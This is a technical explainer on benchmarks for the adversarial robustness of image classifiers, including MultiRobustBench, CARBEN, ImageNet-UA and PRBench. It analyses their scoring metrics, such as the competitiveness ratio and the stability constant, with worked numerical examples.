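Leaving fog out of the ranking may make existing defenses look more robust than they are. When Kang and colleagues trained networks on $\ell_2$ noise, robustness improved substantially against snow, Gabor noise, elastic warps and every other attack they tried except fog. The ranking also has no attack that works by covering part of the picture among its nine types.

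The site doesn't include patch attacks, which can completely change a small area of a picture, for example by putting a sticker on a traffic sign. Dai and colleagues aim to cover changes that people hardly notice, which excludes patches by design. Some newer attacks are also missing. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports results for three of them, Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope, which come from the rebuilt ImageNet-UA. MultiRobustBench also applies only one type of change to a picture at a time, so it doesn't test combinations such as a warp with a little noise.

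### The cost of evaluation

MultiRobustBench has rankings only for CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues say this is because the evaluation is very slow for large networks and large pictures. They don't give a running time in hours, but with 45 rounds for each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures, each model needs up to 450,000 rounds, most of which take at least 20 steps. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels contains 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 picture.

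Adding a dataset would also require training new specialists. Dai and colleagues train three networks for each attack to estimate the best achievable accuracy, or 540 networks for 180 attacks. They have to do this only once per dataset, but adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute even for one network.

When they trained additional networks to study the effects of size and training data, they replaced the two AutoAttack searches with ones that need less computation, such as PGD with ten steps for $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise. They warn that the resulting scores aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard.

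### CARBEN: several changes to one picture

*CARBEN* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) presented a leaderboard for *composite* attacks a year before MultiRobustBench. These attacks apply several changes to the same picture in sequence. The full attack has six components: $\ell_\infty$ noise, hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. A lighter version leaves out the noise.

The order of the changes affects the result. If an attack adds 0.1 to a pixel's brightness of 0.5 and multiplies by 1.2, adding first gives 0.72 and multiplying first gives 0.70. The order matters more for noise and rotation, because rotating a picture blends its pixels, which smooths out any noise added earlier. Six components allow 720 orders, so the attack optimizes the order along with the size of each change. The computing time still rises steeply with the number of components.

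Dai and colleagues object that most of these components are weak. Hue and rotation act on the whole picture, while StAdv and ReColor have many more numbers to adjust and cause more errors with less visible changes. They doubt that accuracy on CARBEN is very informative about robustness to multiple attacks, and they criticize its use of a single strength for each component. Pin-Yu Chen is an author of both papers, so this isn't simply a dispute between rivals.

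Hsiung and colleagues had already given two arguments for their design. The first is that it is more realistic. A camera's aperture changes the brightness of a picture, and a filter on the lens changes its hue and saturation, but no ordinary camera produces optimized pixel noise. The second comes from comparing how the ten best models in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ ranking perform under different attacks, using a rank correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation between accuracy under AutoAttack and accuracy under the full composite attack was only 0.38, and it was 0.16 when the composite attack left out the noise component. They conclude that rankings based only on norm attacks are biased and incomplete.

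The correlations are weak evidence. With only ten models, even a correlation of 0.38 is too low to distinguish from no relation. The top ten models on RobustBench also have similar scores, so small differences can reorder them under any new test. The two rankings might agree much better over the whole table.

Changes that are harmless one at a time can be harmful together, as Tramèr and Boneh's mixtures of noise and rotation suggest, so CARBEN's full sequence could be a strong attack even if its components are weak. Dai and colleagues compare only the individual components with StAdv and ReColor, not the whole sequence. A stronger test would combine the two designs by applying StAdv, ReColor and noise to the same picture.

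### ImageNet-UA: attacks chosen to be unfamiliar

ImageNet-UA uses attacks that differ from the noise most developers train on. Kang and colleagues' version uses $\ell_1$ noise, elastic warps, JPEG changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise, and they advise developers not to train on any of these six. Kaufmann and colleagues later wrote 18 new attacks and adapted one existing warp. From these 19, they selected eight for variety and for their effect on networks of different sizes. They forbid training on these eight, and reserved the other eleven for tuning defenses and for further tests.

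Five of the eight attacks are elastic, JPEG, snow, Gabor noise and one that makes parts of the picture look coarsely pixelated. The other three are Wood, which overlays rings like those in a cut tree trunk; Glitch, which shifts the color channels within horizontal bars; and Kaleidoscope, which covers the picture with colored polygons. Only JPEG resembles the norm-based attack types that make up 55% of MultiRobustBench's average, and it counts for one eighth of the main score. That score uses a single medium strength for each attack, so it needs only eight results per model, which makes it practical to use ImageNet.

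Adding or removing one attack type can reverse the order of two models. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a large network without adversarial training and a smaller network of a related design, trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise. Under $\ell_\infty$ noise of 4/255, the large network labels 0% of pictures correctly and the smaller one 58.0%. Yet their averages over the eight unfamiliar attacks are close, at 19.2% and 22.3%, and the large network does better on five of the eight. Without the JPEG attack, the large network would lead by about 21.9% to 20.0%. It also learned from more pictures, so this isn't a clean test of adversarial training.

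### PRBench: random changes instead of attacks

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, rank models by a different quantity, the probability that a prediction stays correct when the change is random. For a picture $x$ with label $y$, this *probabilistic robustness* is

$$PR(x,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big],$$

where $\delta$ is a random change of size at most $\gamma$ and the bracket equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An attacker needs only one harmful change within the limit, but if such changes are rare, random noise will almost never hit one. Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications can tolerate a small risk of this kind. Their leaderboard covers 229 models on seven datasets and also reports accuracy under attack.

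The two measures can give very different results for the same network. AutoAttack reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 0%, but the network's predictions survive uniform random noise of up to 0.03 (about 8/255) with a probability of 97.64%. Ordinary adversarial training with PGD raises accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.34% and the survival probability to 99.63%. Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern in most of their comparisons and describe better resistance to random noise as a by-product of adversarial training.

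At this noise level, adversarial training lowers the share of all pictures that a network labels correctly. Zhang and colleagues compute the survival probability only over pictures that a model labels correctly before any noise, and adversarial training makes that group smaller. The ordinary network labels 94.85% of clean pictures correctly and the adversarially trained one 83.83%. Multiplying these by the survival probabilities gives about 92.6% of all pictures for the ordinary network and 83.5% for the trained one, so the ordinary network is the better choice for someone who expects only faint random noise and no attacker. At a noise level of 0.12, the trained network does better, with about 79.5% compared with 44.6% for the ordinary one.

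## The competitiveness ratio

Evaluating a model on MultiRobustBench yields 181 accuracies. Dai and colleagues divide each one by the accuracy of specialists, networks trained only on the corresponding attack, and combine the results into a single score, the *competitiveness ratio* (CR).

For one attack $P$ and one model $h$, the ratio is

$$r(h,P)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

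Here $\mathrm{acc}(h,P)$ is the model's robust accuracy and $\mathrm{acc}^*(P)$ is the *reference accuracy*, an estimate of the highest robust accuracy any model can reach on that attack. If the specialists label 40% of pictures correctly under a strong warp and a submitted model labels 30%, its ratio is 75.

The average ranking uses the mean of these ratios and the worst-case ranking uses the lowest:

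$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{ind-avg}}(h;K)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{P}(K)}\,[\,r(h,P)\,],\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{ind-worst}}(h;K)=\min_{P\in K} r(h,P).$$

The label "ind" stands for "individual", because the division happens separately for each attack. With equal weights, the expectation is the mean of the 181 ratios.

Dividing by the reference separates a model's weakness from an attack's difficulty. For example, Kang and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 specialists that label 87.8% of pictures correctly under $\ell_\infty$ noise of 2/255 and 23.1% under noise of 32/255. Suppose a model scores 70% on the faint noise and 20% on the strong noise. It reaches 80% of the specialists' accuracy on the faint noise and 87% on the strong noise, so it is weaker against the faint noise relative to what the specialists achieve. A developer who compared only the plain accuracies would work on the strong noise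 instead.

### Where the reference accuracy comes from

Nobody knows the highest accuracy that a model could reach on any of these attacks, so Dai and colleagues estimate it by training three ResNet-18 networks on each attack and averaging their robust accuracies. They chose ResNet-18, a small standard network, because it takes little compute to train. Three more networks, trained on clean images, provide the reference for when there is no attack.

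Dai and colleagues train each network for 100 epochs, or passes through the training pictures, and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy on the test pictures. This probably makes the references slightly too high, since some versions do well on those pictures by luck. But every leaderboard entry has the same reference for a given attack, so the error can't change the order of entries on that attack, only how much the attack counts compared with others.

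A ratio can exceed 100 because the reference is not really the highest possible accuracy. Many entries use larger networks than the ResNet-18 specialists, and some also use additional training data, so they can score higher. The leading model on RobustBench labels 73.71% of pictures correctly under $\ell_\infty$ noise of 8/255. If the specialists scored 50% against the same attack, the leading model's ratio would be 147. Dai and colleagues consider ratios above 100 useful because the score then reflects improvements in architecture as well as in training.

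The drawback of averaging is that a high ratio on one attack can hide a low ratio on another. A model with ratios of 147 and 53 has the same average, 100, as one that matches the specialists on both.

The references may also be too low for the strongest attacks. Dai and colleagues train each specialist on the same attack, at the same strength, that they test it on. Kang and colleagues found that training at a different strength sometimes gives better accuracy, so they tried a range of strengths and kept the best result. They also had trouble training CIFAR-10 networks on $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ noise beyond a certain strength. If some of Dai and colleagues' specialists had similar trouble, every entry's ratio on those attacks is too high.

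CR corrects for how difficult an attack is for an adversarially trained ResNet-18, which is a small network. Even a well-trained specialist of this kind may fall far below the accuracy that is possible. In a study by Kaufmann and colleagues, people chose the correct label for 91.2% of pictures altered by the eight main ImageNet-UA attacks and 95.4% of unaltered ones. The best network in the same paper labeled 27.7% of the altered pictures correctly. The comparison is loose because the people had a multiple-choice task, but it shows that the altered pictures still contain enough information for far higher accuracy. If human accuracy were the reference, most denominators would be near 90% and the ratio would be little more than plain accuracy on a different scale.

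The references also come from different networks, each specialized in one attack, while an entry must face every attack with the same weights. In Tramèr and Boneh's two-class task, no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks. If separate specialists reached 90% on each, the best possible $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{ind-avg}}$ would be only 55.6. A score of 100 on the leaderboard may also be unreachable for a network of the same size, so the gap between 100 and the best published average, 67.76, doesn't measure the remaining room for improvement. The game between defender and attacker avoids this problem by comparing the model with the single best model for the whole attack set. But estimating that model's accuracy would require training on all 180 attacks together.

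### Two defenses and two rankings

The mean and the minimum can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose there are only two attacks, noise and warps, with reference accuracies of 50% and 40%.

| | Accuracy under noise | Accuracy under warps | Ratios | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 40% | 100 and 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Defense A | 55% | 2% | 110 and 5 | 57.5 | 5 |
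| Defense B | 25% | 20% | 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 |

Defense A leads the average ranking even though it fails on nearly every warped picture. Its ratio of 110 under noise raises its average, but it would still beat B with an average of 52.5 if every ratio were capped at 100. Defense B leads the worst-case ranking by a factor of ten.

Which defense is better depends on the attacker. If the attacker uses noise and warps equally often, A labels 28.5% of the attacked pictures correctly and B labels 22.5%. An attacker who knows A's weakness will use only warps, and then A labels 2% correctly. Security researchers usually assume the second kind of attacker, which is a good reason to publish a worst-case ranking next to the average.

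### Small denominators

Because the ratio divides by the reference accuracy, a point of accuracy raises it more on hard attacks. Each point adds $100/\mathrm{acc}^*$, which is 8.3 if the reference is 12% and 1.1 if it is 90%. A model that improves from 4% to 10% on the harder attack raises its ratio from 33.3 to 83.3, a gain of 50, while the same six-point improvement on the easier attack adds only 6.7.

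References this low do occur. Kang and colleagues' specialists reached 17.3% against the strongest $\ell_2$ noise on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, their specialists reached 12.9% against the strongest $\ell_\infty$ noise and 1.1% against the strongest JPEG attack. A classifier that gave every image the same label would score 1% against that JPEG attack, which is 91% of the reference.

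The average ranking covers 181 conditions, so a gain of 50 on one attack at one strength raises the score by 0.28. But a model that improves at one strength usually improves at neighboring strengths too. Six more percentage points of accuracy at each of eight strengths where the reference accuracy is near 12% would add 2.2 to the average, about the gap between the top two entries in Dai and colleagues' paper.

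Small denominators also magnify measurement errors. Suppose the true reference accuracy is 12% but three training runs give 10%. A model with 6% accuracy then gets a ratio of 60 instead of 50. If the true reference were 90%, the same two-point error would change the ratio of a model with 45% accuracy from 50 to 51.

There is a further oddity in how CR relates to the game it comes from. The defender wins the game if the model's *error* is close to the lowest possible error, whereas CR compares *accuracies*, and the two comparisons can disagree sharply:

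| Reference accuracy | Model's accuracy | Error compared with lowest possible | CR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 4% | 96/88 = 1.09 | 33.3 |
| 90% | 84% | 16/10 = 1.60 | 93.3 |

With a threshold $\gamma$ of 1.25, the defender would win on the hard attack and lose on the easy one. Judged by CR, however, the model is nearly as good as possible on the easy attack and far behind on the hard one. The actual shortfalls are similar, at 8 and 6 points. Comparing errors is stricter than comparing accuracies on easy attacks and more lenient on hard ones. Dai and colleagues present CR as a way to measure success in the game, but a high CR doesn't guarantee that the defender would win.

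### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A classifier that labels every picture "frog" has 10% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, because one tenth of the pictures show frogs. No attack can change its label, so it also scores 10% under all 180 attacks.

A useless classifier that is right 10% of the time under every attack has a ratio of 10% divided by the reference accuracy for each attack. This ratio is lowest where the reference is highest, which is the condition without an attack, where a ResNet-18 trained on clean pictures labels about 95% correctly. The useless classifier's $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{ind-worst}}$ is therefore about 10/95, or 10.5 on the scale of 100. It would lead the worst-case ranking with about three times the best published score, which is 3.30. Dai and colleagues don't report the figure of 10.5, which is calculated here from their formula.

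Any score based on the most damaging attack, with or without the division, would put this classifier ahead of a model that drops below 10% accuracy on some attack. Dai and colleagues point out that every entry does worse than random guessing in the worst case. The average ranking is much less affected. With the six references that Kang and colleagues measured for $\ell_\infty$ noise on CIFAR-10, the constant classifier would average 18.9, far below the leading entry's 67.76.

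The constant classifier can't enter the leaderboard because the rules require nonzero gradients, but an almost constant classifier probably could. A developer could add a fixed amount to an ordinary trained network's "frog" score, large enough for "frog" to win on every picture. The scores would still vary with the picture, so the gradients wouldn't be zero. The network would also meet the other technical conditions, since it would use no randomness or optimization during classification.

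Dai and colleagues found something similar when they tracked $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{ind-worst}}$ over 200 epochs of training on $\ell_\infty$ noise. It fell quickly during the first 50 epochs, then stayed roughly level. They explain that an untrained network guesses essentially at random, so it keeps about 10% accuracy even under the most damaging attack.

However, if the network's answers changed unpredictably whenever a picture changed slightly, an attack would easily find a wrong one. The network keeps its 10% accuracy under attack only if its answers hardly depend on the picture, which makes it an almost constant classifier with ordinary gradients.

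The leaderboard also lists accuracy on clean pictures, which would show that such a network is a poor defense. A milder version would be harder to spot. If the developer raised the "frog" score only moderately, the network might still label most clean pictures correctly, while some frogs became almost impossible to misclassify. This could increase its accuracy under the most damaging attack by a point or two, which might be enough to take the lead when the best ratio is 3.30.

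One remedy would be to subtract 10%, the accuracy of a constant classifier, from both the accuracy and the reference before dividing, so that the constant classifier scores 0. But this would make the small denominators even smaller, since a reference of 12% would become 2%. Requiring a minimum accuracy on clean images would be simpler and would exclude the crudest cases.

### Other ways to combine the results

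Dai and colleagues also consider combining the accuracies first and dividing afterwards, which gives two more versions of CR:

$$\mathrm{CR}_{\text{exp}}(h;K)=100\times\frac{\mathbb{E}_P\,\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathbb{E}_P\,\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},\qquad \mathrm{CR}_{\text{max}}(h;K)=100\times\frac{\min_{P}\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\min_{P}\mathrm{acc}^*(P)}.$$

The name $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{max}}$ refers to the maximum error, which corresponds to the minimum accuracy. Other papers use no reference at all and report the plain average accuracy or the union accuracy. For Defenses A and B, the results are:

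| Measure | Calculation | Defense A | Defense B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{ind-avg}}$ | Mean of the ratios | 57.5 | 50 |
| $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{exp}}$ | Mean accuracy / mean reference | 63.3 | 50 |
| Plain average | Mean accuracy | 28.5% | 22.5% |
| $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{ind-worst}}$ | Lowest ratio | 5 | 50 |
| $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{max}}$ | Lowest accuracy / lowest reference | 5 | 50 |
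| Union accuracy | Share of pictures that survive both attacks | 0% to 2% | 0% to 20% |

The union accuracy is a range because it depends on whether noise and warps cause errors on the same pictures.

The denominator of $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{exp}}$ is the same for every model, so ranking models by $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{exp}}$ gives the same order as ranking them by average accuracy. Likewise, ranking by $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{max}}$ gives the same order as ranking by each model's lowest accuracy. The references affect the order only if the division is done separately for each attack.

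Dai and colleagues found that $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{exp}}$ ranked the top three entries in the same order as plain average accuracy, so the separate division and its 540 reference networks did not change the top of that ranking. $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{max}}$ selected the same top three as the worst-case ranking but reversed their order.

A small example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the references for two attacks are 40% and 24%. Defense C scores 1.0% and 1.2%, so its ratios are 2.5 and 5.0. Defense D scores 1.6% and 0.8%, so its ratios are 4.0 and 3.3. C has the higher minimum accuracy (1.0% vs. 0.8%), but D has the higher minimum ratio (3.3 vs. 2.5).

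The differences at this level are tiny. The top two entries in the worst-case ranking have ratios of 3.30 and 3.04. If both came from an attack with a reference accuracy of 50%, they would correspond to accuracies of 1.65% and 1.52%, a gap of 13 pictures out of 10,000. A different sample of test pictures could easily reverse their order.

Dai and colleagues also report that $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{exp}}$ and $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{max}}$ gave higher scores than the versions they chose. For $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{max}}$, this follows from the formula. It divides the model's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference, which can't be larger than the reference for the attack that produced that accuracy, so the result is never below the lowest ratio. The formula for $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{exp}}$ doesn't guarantee a higher score. It gives a weighted mean of the same ratios, with more weight on attacks that have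 high references, and this is higher than the unweighted mean only if a model comes closer to the specialists on easy attacks than on hard ones.

They divide separately mainly because comparing each accuracy with the reference for the same attack makes the scores easier to interpret. I find this convincing for the worst-case score but less so for the average. A $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{ind-worst}}$ of 50 means that the model reaches at least half of the specialists' accuracy on every tested attack, whereas $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{max}}$ may divide an accuracy under warps by a reference for noise. But Defense A's average of 57.5 is the mean of 110 and 5 and doesn't describe its performance on either attack. Its $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{exp}}$ of 63.3 has a more direct meaning, since A gives 57 correct answers for every 90 that the specialists give.

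Their other reason is that the difficulty of the attacks biases the plain average and the union accuracy. Suppose even the best model does no better than chance against one of the attacks. Then no model can have a union accuracy above about 10% on CIFAR-10, however well it resists the others. Dividing by the reference prevents one very hard attack from determining the score. But the ratio on such an attack is not very informative, because the constant classifier would get 100 on it.

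Union accuracy has another disadvantage on a leaderboard with 20 strengths per attack type. A picture that survives the strongest attack of a type should also survive the weaker ones, so only the strongest version of each of the nine attack types would affect the score. The score would therefore depend heavily on the choice of maximum strength. Separate ratios use all the strengths, but they don't account for an attacker who picks the most damaging attack for each picture, which is the main reason to report union accuracy as well.

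### UAR, mUAR and UA2

Scoring models against specialists is older than MultiRobustBench. In the first version of ImageNet-UA, Kang and colleagues defined *Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness* (UAR) for one attack type at six strengths:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}(h,A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{acc}^*(A,\varepsilon_k)}.$$

This is $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{exp}}$ for a single attack type with equal weights. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the UAR values for six attack types. The references come from ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 and ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10. Kang and colleagues recommend keeping them fixed even for entries with other architectures, so that scores stay comparable.

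Dai and colleagues object that mUAR weights each attack type equally, so the difficulty of the types can still bias it. This objection seems mistaken, because UAR already divides by the specialists' accuracy before averaging, so a type on which everyone does badly doesn't automatically lower the score. $\mathrm{CR}_{\text{ind-avg}}$ also weights all nine types equally.

The two scores differ in how they treat the strengths within an attack type. Suppose a type has two strengths, with reference accuracies of 90% and 12%. A model with accuracies of 81% and 0% gets a UAR of 79.4, while one with 45% and 12% gets 55.9. Averaging the separate ratios gives 45 and 75, which reverses the order. UAR gives more weight to resistance to weak attacks because the specialists get most of their correct answers against them.

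Adding before dividing also keeps small denominators from distorting UAR, and Kang and colleagues say that their normalization makes attacks of different strengths comparable "in a stable way". For their JPEG attack on ImageNet-100, the six reference accuracies are 85.0%, 83.2%, 79.3%, 72.8%, 34.8% and 1.1%. A constant classifier scores 1% at every strength, which gives a UAR of 1.7. The mean of its six separate ratios would be 16.5, almost entirely because of the last ratio.

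Kang and colleagues chose strengths at which the specialists do about equally well across attack types, so dividing by the references changes little in their benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the six references for each type add up to between 372 and 444 percentage points. A point of accuracy therefore counts at most 1.2 times as much for one type as for another. If they had divided the accuracy at each strength by its own reference, a point at the strongest $\ell_\infty$ noise would have counted about four times as much as a point at the weakest.

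The 2023 version of ImageNet-UA has no references at all. Kaufmann and colleagues replaced mUAR with *Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy* (UA2), the plain average over eight attacks:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{acc}(h,A,\varepsilon_A).$$

Computing UA2 doesn't require specialist models or division by small numbers. When Kaufmann and colleagues re-evaluated two networks with different random starting points for the attacks, the standard deviations of the scores were only 0.1 and 0.04 percentage points.

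UA2 doesn't show whether a low accuracy comes from a weak defense or a hard attack. For example, the $\ell_\infty$-trained network with an average of 22.3% labels 47.9% of pictures correctly under the Wood attack and 2.5% under Kaleidoscope. Kaleidoscope contributes only 0.3 points to this average, so doubling the accuracy there would barely raise it. People labeled 93.0% of the Kaleidoscope pictures correctly, so the pictures are still recognizable. But without a network trained on Kaleidoscope to compare against, it's unclear whether 2.5% is a poor result for a network of this kind or close to the best that current training can achieve.

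## The stability constant

Dai and colleagues designed the *stability constant* (SC) to detect sudden drops in accuracy when an attack changes a little, for example when a defender who knows $\ell_2$ noise up to 0.50 faces noise of 0.51. CR measures how much accuracy a model keeps compared with specialists, but not how suddenly it drops. Lower SC values are better, and the leaderboard lists them next to CR but doesn't use them for the ranking.

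### How to compute SC

Judging whether two attacks differ only slightly requires a scale that covers both noise and warps. The limit ε can't be that scale because its units differ between attack types. Dai and colleagues therefore give each attack $P$ a *difficulty score* $s(P)$, the error rate of a ResNet-18 trained on that attack. If the ResNet-18's accuracy is 66%, the difficulty is 34%.

SC is the largest change in a model's accuracy per point of difficulty:

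$$L_\alpha(h)=\max_{\substack{P_1\in K_{\text{learner}},\;P_2\in K\\ P_1\neq P_2,\;|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|\le\alpha}}\frac{|\mathrm{acc}(h,P_1)-\mathrm{acc}(h,P_2)|}{|s(P_1)-s(P_2)|}.$$

$P_1$ is either an attack that the defender knows or no attack. $P_2$ is any scored attack whose difficulty is within $\alpha$ of $P_1$'s. Dai and colleagues set $\alpha$ at 3 percentage points.

Suppose a model knows only $\ell_2$ noise at 0.5, and the results are as follows:

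| Attack | Difficulty | Model's accuracy | Accuracy gap / difficulty gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_2$ noise (known) | 34% | 66% | |
| Color shift | 35% | 64% | 2/1 = 2 |
| Warp | 36% | 26% | 40/2 = 20 |
| Stronger warp | 39% | 10% | Outside the window |

The SC is 20, the larger of the two ratios. It shows the model's weakness against the warp, which is barely harder than the noise for a specialist but lowers this model's score by 40 points.

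In their slides, Dai and colleagues describe SC as the fluctuation in accuracy under a slightly harder attack, but the formula also counts slightly easier attacks because it uses absolute differences. For the same reason, an unexpected gain in accuracy raises SC as much as an unexpected loss.

The formula also counts two attacks as neighbors if they are about equally difficult, even if they change the image in unrelated ways. The leaderboard's steps are too coarse to include $\ell_2$ noise at 0.51, so in practice SC mostly compares familiar noise with unfamiliar attacks of similar difficulty.

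### The published values

Dai and colleagues group the entries by the attacks used in training:

| Training attacks | SC of each entry, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | Variation regularization 1801; synthetic training pictures 2056.5; TRADES 2164; PGD training 2309.5 |
| $\ell_2$ | Synthetic training pictures 457.71; variation regularization 904.71; TRADES 940.29; PGD training 1110 |
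| LPIPS | PAT with variation regularization 4947; PAT 5823 |
| $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ | Random choice of attack 1494; single search over all norms 1803; random choice with extra data 1901.25; "max" strategy 2145; "avg" strategy 2502 |
| None | Manifold regularization 1.75 |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the outputs for a clean picture and its attacked version. The two entries with synthetic pictures also use larger networks than the other $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ entries.

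Variation regularization lowers SC in all three groups that include it. Compared with the same kind of training without it, SC falls by 22% for $\ell_\infty$, 18% for $\ell_2$ and 15% for LPIPS.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the benchmark but don't report SC. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, they compare their method with four leaderboard entries by clean accuracy, average CR and training compute.

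### How variation regularization works

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, start from the idea that an attacker needs the network's outputs to move. For each training picture, they search for two attacked versions, both within the training limit, whose outputs are as far apart as possible. This distance, averaged over pictures, is the network's *variation*. They add it to the usual adversarial training loss:

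$$\min_{f}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

Here $S(x_i)$ contains the versions of picture $x_i$ that the training attack allows, and $h$ gives the network's output scores. If one version of the frog picture gets scores of 4 for "frog" and 1 for "truck", and the other gets 1 and 5, the distance between the two sets of scores is 5. With $\lambda=0.1$, this adds 0.5 to the loss. The penalty doesn't depend on the correct label, so the first term is needed to keep the answers right.

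The argument for the penalty has two steps. First, the expected loss under a broader attack exceeds the expected loss under the training attack by at most a constant times the variation over the broader attack. The defender can't measure this variation, because the broader attack is unknown. The second step is therefore to assume that a network with little variation over the training attack also has little over the broader one. Dai and colleagues prove this for linear networks and $\ell_p$ attacks, under a condition on the weights. For ordinary networks they have only measurements from 315 saved versions of ResNet-18. Plotted against the variation over the training attack, the variation over the broader attack stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope. They acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict the actual loss poorly.

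Variation regularization helps against some unfamiliar attacks. A ResNet-18 trained on $\ell_2$ noise correctly labeled only 0.76% of pictures when the attacker could choose between that noise and StAdv warps. With regularization, it correctly labeled 34.40%. Its accuracy under the training attack rose slightly, from 66.65% to 67.38%, and its clean accuracy fell from 88.49% to 85.21%. Clean accuracy fell more for a larger network trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise, from 85.93% to 72.73%. When combined with PAT, the method barely reduced clean accuracy.

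*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, gives a bound that also covers attacks that don't contain the training attack. The bound depends on how far each attack can move the outputs from those for the clean picture. The paper also compares variation regularization with penalties that need less computation, using twelve attacks. For networks trained on $\ell_2$ noise, variation regularization raised average accuracy from 44.25% to 48.94%. A penalty that uses random noise instead of searching for harmful changes reached 49.16%, but it lowered accuracy under the training attack by about 3 points. Much of the benefit against unfamiliar attacks therefore seems to come from smoother outputs in general, which don't require a search for the two most distant versions.

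These direct measurements are better evidence for the method than its lower SC, because SC may depend on very few attacks.

### Near ties between difficulty scores

A value of 5,823 would mean that accuracy changes by 5,823 points for each point of difficulty. No model can lose that much accuracy, so the value must come from dividing by a very small number. The following arithmetic isn't in the paper by Dai and colleagues, and it assumes that accuracy and difficulty are both in percentage points, as their definition implies.

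An accuracy gap can't exceed 100 points, so an SC of 5823 requires two attacks whose difficulties differ by at most 100/5823 = 0.0172 points, or fewer than two of the 10,000 test pictures. This model labels only 71.58% of clean pictures correctly, so its accuracy gap can't exceed 71.58 points, and the largest possible difficulty gap falls to 0.0123 points. Even the $\ell_2$ entry with an SC of 457.71 requires two attacks whose difficulties are within 0.22 points of each other.

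The decimals suggest that a single pair of attacks determines all the values in a group. The four $\ell_2$ values are all multiples of 1/7 (0.71 is 5/7 and 0.29 is 2/7), as they would be if the same two attacks produced them all and the difficulties of those attacks differed by 7/3 of a test picture. Thirds of a picture are possible because the reference accuracies are averages over three training runs. The accuracy gaps would then be 10.68, 21.11, 21.94 and 25.90 points, though a larger difficulty gap with proportionally larger accuracy gaps would also fit. The $\ell_\infty$ values fit a difficulty gap of two pictures and accuracy gaps between 36.02 and 46.19 points.

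This explanation agrees with Dai and colleagues' finding that lowering the window $\alpha$ to 1 point, or raising it, generally left SC unchanged. Two attacks more than 1 point apart can't have a ratio above 100, so they can't set an SC in the hundreds or thousands.

Mixed units, such as accuracies as percentages and difficulties as fractions, could also produce large values. But then the two attacks behind the $\ell_\infty$ values would be 2 points apart, and lowering $\alpha$ to 1 would have excluded them.

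### Variation between training runs

Differences as small as 0.0172 points are probably much smaller than the error in the difficulty scores. Training the same network again with a different random seed gives a slightly different result. *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training* (2023) reports accuracies over ten seeds on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The standard deviations of two training methods differed by up to 0.26 points, so at least one standard deviation was 0.26 points or more. Many labels in this experiment were wrong, which may have increased the variation.

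But much less variation would still be a problem. If single runs had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the difference between two three-run averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 points, almost five times 0.0172. Retraining the references could therefore separate the nearly tied attacks and create new near ties. If the difficulty gap behind PAT's score grew from 0.01 to 0.1 points, that pair's ratio would fall from 5823 to about 582 without any change to the model.

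Near ties in difficulty can also hide the failures that SC should detect. In the worked example, the color shift lowers the model's accuracy by only 2 points, while the warp lowers it by 40. If the color shift's difficulty were 34.01% instead of 35%, its ratio would be 200, ten times the warp's, and the published SC would reflect the color shift instead of the warp.

A simpler measure would be the largest loss of accuracy within the window, without the division. In the example, it would be 40 points in both cases. It would still depend on which attacks fall inside the window, but small errors in the difficulty scores would rarely change it much.

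### Comparing SC between models

The MultiRobustBench site recommends using SC only to compare defenses with the same training threat model. One reason is that the knowledge set determines which pairs of attacks count. PAT has 21 known conditions on the leaderboard and an $\ell_2$-trained model has 5, so PAT has about four times as many chances of a near tie. If the 181 difficulties were scattered at random over a range of 80 points, PAT would have about 1.5 pairs within 0.0172 points on average, and the $\ell_2$ model would have about 0.4.

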